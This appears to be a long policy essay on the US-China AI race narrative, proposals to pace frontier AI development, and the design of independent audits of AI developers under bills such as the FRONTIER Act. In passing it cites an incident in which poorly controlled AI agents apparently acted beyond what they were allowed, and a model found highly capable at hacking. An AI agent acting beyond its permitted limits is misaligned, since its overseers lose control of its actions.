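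Regional jobs give data centres less political protection than they gave the tank plant in Ohio. A large data centre employs many builders for a few years but needs relatively few people to run it. It can bring a county a lot of tax revenue, but it also uses land, water and electricity. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed having AI data centres built in their area. Many voters would therefore be glad to see a data centre cancelled.

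### How companies use the argument about China

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that American companies could fall behind Chinese ones if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. AI Now lists later uses of the same argument against a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust bills and a bill on AI accountability. It calls the current version the "AI arms race 2.0" because companies now use the rivalry with China to ask for public investment, subsidies and export controls as well as lighter regulation.

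Their submissions to the government support this, though the companies asked for different things. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones could not rely on fair use, an exception to copyright, the race would effectively be over. It also asked for relief from state AI laws. That same month Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, government testing of models for security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Anthropic therefore used the race to argue for some safety measures as well as for more compute.

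That October OpenAI warned the White House of an "electron gap", an echo of the missile gap. It said China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. Unlike the forecasts of Soviet missiles, these figures are for power stations that exist. But China added that capacity for its whole economy, and much of it was solar and wind power, whose average output is well below its maximum. OpenAI used the comparison to support a request for wider tax credits for data centres.

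Legislators of both parties have adopted the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this language has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation, and quotes Sam Altman asking senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Almost any serious safety test would slow a developer down a little, so his condition could rule out most such tests.

An arms race doesn't have to loosen safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs. During the Cold War, he proposed numerical limits on the risk that nuclear power could impose on the public. His example shows that strict limits were possible, but the era as a whole is mixed evidence because American nuclear weapons plants of the same period, such as Hanford in Washington State, badly contaminated the land around them.

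Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, questions whether the race exists in the form that companies describe. In a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". The strongest versions of that story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to gain from them. The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, is mainly between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* says that China's strategy favours long-term development instead.

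### The case that the race is real

Chinese AI companies are close behind the American leaders, whatever China's government intends. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts them six or seven months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The estimates may differ partly because of which models each one counts, since laboratories also have models they haven't released.

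Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has described AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The possibility that this will change matters to anyone planning a data centre that will open in 2029.

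More compute also makes models more capable. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell by about 11% for every tenfold increase in training compute. Better methods have since reduced the compute needed for a given result, but the leading developers still use more for each new generation of models. The chip controls provide further evidence. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to Nvidia chips abroad.

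AI also has real military uses. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help select targets, helped strike more than 1,000 in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The same article describes a strike that killed about 120 children at a school, which press reports blamed partly on over-reliance on AI. A government that expects to fight a war could not ignore the system's speed, even though speed alone is a poor measure of a weapon's value.

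AI companies also have paying customers, who don't buy models to beat China. So the compute race isn't fully self-sustaining, because its purpose hasn't lapsed. It does fit Greif and Laitin's idea of a self-reinforcing institution, because each lease and loan makes the race harder to stop. How much harder will become clear only if the purpose weakens.

### What spending would be if China stopped

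Richardson's equation can describe two American companies that react to each other, with China supplying part of the constant pressure on both. With the same invented numbers as before, each company settles at a level of 50. If China supplies 2 of the 10 points of constant pressure and then stops competing, both companies fall to 40. If it supplies 8, they fall to 10. In either case, if one American company stops and China keeps competing, the other company falls to 20.

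It is unknown how much of the pressure to spend comes from China, but China probably has little effect on the companies' own budgets. Alphabet's commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, and it is hard to find anything in China that would explain this. Competition with OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon explains it better. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, similarly describes two races, one between companies and one between superpowers. China matters more for public support, because chip controls and much of the case against state safety laws would lose their main justification if it dropped out of the race.

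Chinese developers also learn from American models, for example by training on their answers (called distillation), a link between the two countries' progress that Richardson's model leaves out. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't do this. By that estimate, about half of China's progress towards closing the gap comes from following American developers, so American progress helps to maintain the threat that people cite as a reason for more progress.

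Future events could show which explanation is right:

| If spending depends mainly on | One would expect |
| --- | --- |
| China | Large cuts after a verified agreement with China, or after its developers fell years behind |
| Rivalry between American companies | Little change after a Chinese halt, but cuts if a leading American rival cut back |
| Customers | Budgets that follow revenue and the price of renting chips |
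| The arrangement's own momentum | New projects, or public rescues of old ones, after demand and Chinese competition had both weakened |

The last row refers to new projects because finishing old ones may be sensible, as in the $10 billion example. It also helps to ask supporters of the race what would make them recommend less spending. If they treat Chinese progress as a reason for America to catch up or stay ahead, and Chinese weakness as a reason for it to press its advantage, no news from China could persuade them to recommend less.

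The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was a partial test. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters attributed the November sell-off to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow construction. Investors weren't reacting to a Chinese retreat, so the fall provides little evidence about the first row.

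The race depends on lenders who can change their minds. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, has about $50 billion of debt. Horowitz reports that the cost of insuring this debt against default reached 1,314 basis points, or about $1.3 million a year for every $10 million of debt. The largest companies have other income, so they can keep spending longer if lenders pull back. Their 2027 budgets, which they normally announce early in the year, will be a better guide than share prices to what drives the race. If they cut new orders sharply while Chinese developers keep advancing, money will look more important than competition with China or momentum.

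### Proposals to slow down together

Many people inside the companies would like a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. In the letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that competitive pressure discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

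Dario Amodei went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed what poorly controlled agents might do. He proposed first embedded evaluators, then limits on the pace of development agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

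Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with the call to slow down. Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Amodei accepts part of that argument. In his plan, the United States keeps its lead and its chip controls, and thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists three chip bills he wants Congress to pass.

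ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that American developers have more room to slow down than Trump fears. If they held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would go about that long without a new one to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute would shrink the lead, but perhaps by less than one would expect. A developer that quadruples its training compute every year would fall only six months behind schedule if it gave up half of that compute. Six months is still most of the present gap, so the estimate of how much China relies on American models matters a great deal.

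In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) doubts that the lead is long enough. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years. The group wants the United States to pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Its plan for a joint pause includes elaborate checks against cheating, but Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" about world leaders setting self-interest aside.

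### The cartel objection

Sacks answered Amodei's September essay by telling the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", as quoted by Townhall. The American Conservative also called the plan a cartel that would greatly benefit Anthropic. The objection has some force, because if three companies each spend $10 billion on a new model mainly to take customers from one another, all three could save the money by agreeing not to build one. Their customers would then be left with older models.

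American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a concern for safety is not an automatic defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, because competitors can't decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

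Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and wanted the government to mediate or at least enable the discussions. Companies may lawfully lobby together for a law that slows all of them down. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but it also proposes a structure for safety talks.

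The terms of an agreement would show a good deal about its purpose. A limit on only the most capable models would let weaker companies catch up, which a cartel of leading companies would want to prevent. Sacks's description would fit a limit that also stopped smaller rivals from advancing, came with an understanding about prices, or let the companies set the pace themselves and keep their reasons secret. Whether the public gained would still depend on how dangerous the next models were.

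### Anthropic's six-week delay

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November 2026. The company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that no security incident prompted the decision, that Anthropic may extend the delay and that smaller-scale research will continue. The company is moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring.

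The AI Futures Project's model suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, and Anthropic can use what it learns when training begins.

Waiting periods would do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that imposes such waits on every frontier developer, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that 60 days would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and 14 days by about five weeks. These estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm its forecasts.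 Even four months is well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since only the company knew the original date. But Anthropic had disclosed it in the October prospectus for its share sale, where it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so the delay is probably genuine. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

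OpenAI has also paused, stopping its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Outside testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Both companies were therefore willing to give up a few weeks, despite the pressure to keep going. Neither had to cancel a lease or buy fewer chips, and a developer can use chips that aren't training a new model to serve customers. A longer slowdown would be harder to afford because the rent and interest would still be due.

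## How current audit proposals compare

No law gave Astra's outside testers a say in its release. Several proposals would give evaluators a legal role, and they differ mainly in how much control the company keeps over its evaluator.

### Two kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and require two checks. Every large developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it had followed its own safety framework. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a government-licensed private assessor, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The second check is needed because a developer could pass the first by following a weak framework.

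The table compares both with METR's current position at Anthropic, which rests on an agreement between the two.

| | Yearly auditor (FRONTIER Act) | Licensed assessor (FRONTIER Act) | METR at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses it | The developer | The developer, from those the government has licensed | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | No rule, so presumably the developer | METR's donors, though METR accepts free tokens |
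| What it may see | Whatever is reasonably necessary, perhaps only on site and without taking notes | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under narrower security rules | Roughly what an employee can see, with some exceptions |
| What it may publish | The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report | The same, but officials can challenge the redactions | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly dispute |
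| How it can lose its position | The developer hires someone else | The developer hires someone else, or the government revokes the licence | Anthropic ends the arrangement |
| When it ends or comes up for review | No end date | No end date, but a yearly report to Congress on the market for assessors | No date in law |

The bill's biggest improvement on current practice is the access it would give assessors. A developer that refused its assessor necessary access could be fined up to $1 million a day, so the assessor wouldn't have to stay on good terms with the company to see its records. The assessor would also send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a gentler tone before any official had read it. METR and Redwood changed the tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after OpenAI commented.

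The public would see only the redacted version, which the developer would publish, and the full report would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The bill does not give the assessor a right to say publicly that a redaction is unjustified, though METR can do so at Anthropic.

The bill also doesn't protect employees who speak up. Any member of the public could confidentially report a serious safety incident, so *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, slightly overstates the problem when it objects that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors' June draft protected such employees from losing their jobs, and the July bill dropped this. After the dismissals at OpenAI, the lack of job protection is a serious gap in a system that depends on interviews with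 staff.

The standard assessors would apply is also looser than it sounds, because a developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, would pass because the expected damage is only $10 billion. An assessor would have to estimate the benefits as well as the dangers, and the company knows more about the benefits than the assessor does and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

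### Licensed competitors

The licensed assessors come from regulatory markets, an idea Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out in 2019. Clark worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded Anthropic. In their scheme, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each company must hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government checks the regulators instead of trying to keep up with the technology.

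Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance, which the FRONTIER Act partly resembles, makes joining voluntary. A developer that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

Supporters mainly like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises it for licensing assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which has promoted the model for years, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would help with outdated tests and thresholds, because an assessor whose methods had become obsolete would lose its licence.

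Catastrophes are too rare to be a good basis for judging assessors. Suppose a good assessor keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at its clients to 1%, and a lenient one lets it rise to 2%. The good assessor has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe and the lenient one has an 82% chance, so their records will probably look identical. The government would have to judge their work in some other way, which requires experts of its own.

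How the government pays assessors also matters. In *Both eyes open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a regulatory market with evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually copy whatever has worked for others. They considered bounties, which pay a private regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. In the model, companies learn to match their behaviour to how hard the regulators are looking, which leaves regulators little reason to invest in better methods. The researchers recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

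The FRONTIER Act is closer to the second scheme. An assessor keeps its licence unless it breaks the rules or a developer it has verified falls short. In the latter case, it can still keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which seems to allow a second organisation to repeat the first one's work. If used regularly, that power would have the same effect in AI as the repeat measurements had in Gujarat.

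Choice and payment are the main weaknesses that remain. Nothing in the bill stops a developer from replacing a strict assessor with a milder one, though the regulations could. In the earlier worked example, leniency paid whenever p·V > q·L, where p is the chance of losing a client worth V, and q is the chance of exposure, which costs the tester L. Under the bill, exposure could cost the assessor its licence and therefore all of its clients. If it has k clients of equal value, L is kV, and leniency pays whenever

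p > q·k

With the same invented probabilities as before, 0.4 and 0.1, an assessor needs more than four clients for honesty to be more profitable. There are so few top-tier developers that an assessor would need nearly all of them as clients before the threat to its licence outweighed the threat of losing one client, and these companies already dislike evaluators who also work for their rivals.

The bill also weakens the deterrent of lawsuits by making licensed assessors immune from suits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Few organisations might take on the work without this immunity, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But it would leave a careless assessor with only its licence and reputation to lose.

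Congress could handle payment by pooling fees and assigning assessors, as Gujarat did. The bill already directs the under secretary to collect fees from large developers to pay for a public register, and a second fee could pay for assessments.

### Anthropic's draft and the power to stop a model

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The fullest account of the reaction is on thezvi, which collects comments from several people who had read it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill was reasonable and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing one at all. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to those in the FRONTIER Act, and was glad that auditors' work would be ongoing.

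He was more critical of the decision not to license auditors, who he thought would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Research on New York's emissions stations partly supports him. Those stations competed on leniency, but they did so even with state licences, so a licence seems necessary but not sufficient. Much depends on whether the government is willing to revoke it.

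The sharpest dispute was over who may stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, broadly defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Courts could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. They couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The developer could get a hearing within weeks, but it would be held by the secretary who had issued the order or by someone the secretary had picked.

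Letting a president block a company's models gives a politician a lot of power. At its August revenue rate, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion in sales if an order blocked all its models for 45 days. A president who disliked the company could threaten an order to win concessions that had nothing to do with safety. Bullock accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit this power, because it is among the easiest to abuse.

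The bill contains some protection against misuse. The secretary would have to give reasons, tell Congress within three days and lift the order once the danger had passed. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. The licensing power has fewer limits, and a hostile administration could use it to punish an assessor for passing a company it disliked. The under secretary who holds that power would owe the job to the commerce secretary. The bill doesn't require anyone to explain the under secretary's dismissal to Congress, whereas a president must do so after removing the Pentagon's director of testing.

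Anthropic's draft goes much further to protect developers. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, says that the government would have to show a court that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. State courts would lose their power to suspend a model. Calvin concludes that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does.

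The draft therefore reduces the danger of political misuse but makes it very hard to stop a model. Even the FRONTIER Act may not allow action early enough. Fathom wants officials to be able to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. As written, the Act requires a developer to tell its assessor how it intends to respond to a recommendation, and the assessor gives an opinion on that response, but the Act largely leaves it to future regulations to decide whether the developer must then do anything. Those regulations could let the government order specific fixes without giving it more power to shut a company down.

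Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that Anthropic's own policy framework from June had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as those in the framework. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A more precise clause would address some of the criticism, but it wouldn't create a licence for auditors or make a dangerous model easier to stop.

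### How often to audit, and who would do it

Illinois has gone further than Congress. It will require yearly audits from 2028, and a company can't call these off after a bad report, as it could if it had invited the auditor. But a yearly audit is slow for a field that moves this fast, since the latest audit would be six months old on average.

A proposal in Massachusetts would require a review every four months, which would cut the average age of the latest review to two months. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would report at least every six months, and also within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

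More frequent reviews need more reviewers. If a full review took one team about 11 weeks, as METR's November assessment of Anthropic did, reviewing four developers once a year would take 44 team-weeks. Reviewing them every six months would take 88, and every four months 132, or nearly three teams working all year. Three teams of six would take up about half of METR's staff to cover four companies and one kind of risk. Later reviews should go faster because the reviewers would already know the company, but the bill also requires auditors for every developer in the tier below.

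The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of assessors. Developers wouldn't need an assessor until a year after the government had licensed one with room for a client, and assessors could subcontract specialised work, for example on biological weapons, while remaining responsible for it. But the first such licence would start the one-year period for every company in the top tier. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on how many assessors there were, how independent they were and whether they could meet demand, which would warn Congress of a shortage but wouldn't get more assessors trained.

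Strict independence rules make the shortage of qualified assessors worse. The bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, but most people who can test a frontier model learned to do so while working in it. Regulations that excluded anyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would remove some obvious conflicts of interest, but they would also disqualify many of the best candidates.

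A shortage of assessors would also weaken the threat to revoke a licence. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 left large companies with four big auditors. Three years later, one of the four, KPMG, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors settled with the firm instead of indicting it, partly because they feared reducing the number to three. A government with only two or three licensed AI assessors would be tempted to avoid revoking a licence for the same reason.

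### Public evaluators

The government could instead do the testing itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compare nine auditing regimes from other industries and conclude that the right division of work between public bodies and private firms depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to check a company's claims. All three are high for advanced AI, so they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could handle tests that need only ordinary access to the model, as well as reviews of management and security, which are routine in other industries.

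A public evaluator doesn't lose income when it gives a harsh verdict, and if the law also gives it a right of access, the company can't shut it out. It may be easier to trust with secrets if it has a security clearance. In Europe, the AI Office already has the legal powers but may not have enough staff to use them. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. If 200 people cost $250,000 each per year, the total would be $50 million a year, which is five times the American centre's 2026 budget but less than Anthropic's revenue for a single day.

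Public testing probably faces bigger obstacles than money. Governments struggle to match the salaries developers pay, but public examiners can also defer to the companies they visit, as the New York Fed's did, and public bodies depend on politicians. The defence secretary cut the Pentagon's independent testing office with a memo, and the American AI centre changed its name and purpose when the administration changed. Using both public and private evaluators would make it harder for a company or a minister to suppress a finding, provided each evaluator could see the other's evidence.

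### A role for public-interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different safeguard in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They noticed that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate, such as frequent contact and trust, also make capture easier. Rotating officials, as nuclear regulators do, can reduce capture but destroys some of the trust. They suggested instead adding a public-interest group as a third party. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to go to court. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator.

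The group could be captured too, or be so hostile that it blocked sensible agreements. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed making the role contestable, so that a rival group could take it over by persuading people that it would represent them better.

The FRONTIER Act gives part of this role to state attorneys general. Those who opt in would receive assessors' reports, could ask for a review of excessive redactions and could sue a developer that broke the rules. Attorneys general are elected or appointed officials with their own ambitions, but they don't answer to the commerce secretary, so the federal government couldn't quietly ignore an unfavorable report.

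A consumer or safety group would get only the redacted version. Giving it more would mean trusting another organisation with valuable secrets, and many of the groups that know enough about AI share donors and friends with the evaluators. A more cautious option would be to let a few cleared members read the full reports and attend the meetings where a developer and its assessor discuss repairs, without copying anything. That would deal with private bargaining that doesn't appear in the reports. It wouldn't help much with technical errors, because the group might be no better than the government at noticing them.

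### Liability instead of inspection

Liability gives a company a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, if the company knows that it will have to pay for any harm it causes. The company can choose the precautions itself, so nobody needs to license, pay or supervise inspectors who might be captured.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when the company understands the risk better than a regulator does. Liability also costs little to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when the company couldn't pay for all the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

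AI companies fit both descriptions. They know far more about their models than any regulator. But suppose a company with assets of $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, while the most the company can expect to pay is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

It has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion to remove the risk, although the public would gain from spending up to $10 billion. Victims might also find it hard to prove that a particular model helped someone make a weapon.

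The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in 2024. Courts would award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that a company would pay for the risk while it still could. Governments could also require insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect their clients, as the nuclear operators' insurer did through INPO's grades. The company would again be paying its inspector, but this inspector would lose its own money if it were too lenient. But insurers may refuse to cover the largest risks. Congress capped nuclear operators' liability in 1957 because private insurers wouldn't cover the worst possible accident.

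Liability and inspection can work together, but how well depends on who is protected from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act protects the assessor but leaves the developer subject to general state law on harm. Ball's proposal would protect the developer as well, at least when a customer misuses a model. A developer with that protection has less reason to look for dangers that its assessor missed.

### What Congress has done

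In a press release carried by Capitol Releases, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also wanted some flaws fixed. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The Democrats' victory in the November elections changed those plans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, a Republican who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

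The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the July bill's preemption clause, so the bill might have stopped the Illinois audits before they began. The outline that Trahan released on 19 November would instead make federal law a minimum and let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That would protect the public if a federal assessor or official were captured, since a state could keep its own check. It could also lead to disputes over which law is more protective, because a state audit might be more frequent than the federal one but narrower.

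Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Keith (2026) reports in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Frank Pallone, a Democrat, will probably then chair the committee in charge.

At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and a privacy campaigner agreed. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports that Utah is considering mandatory audits and looking for a way to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, replied that legislators should first define what an audit would measure,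 and suggested building on international standards. This would make audits easier to compare, but they might mostly measure paperwork because few settled methods exist.

Until Congress acts, the voluntary White House accord is the only national promise of independent evaluation. It was quick to arrange because it needed no legislation, but it leaves all six questions in the table open.
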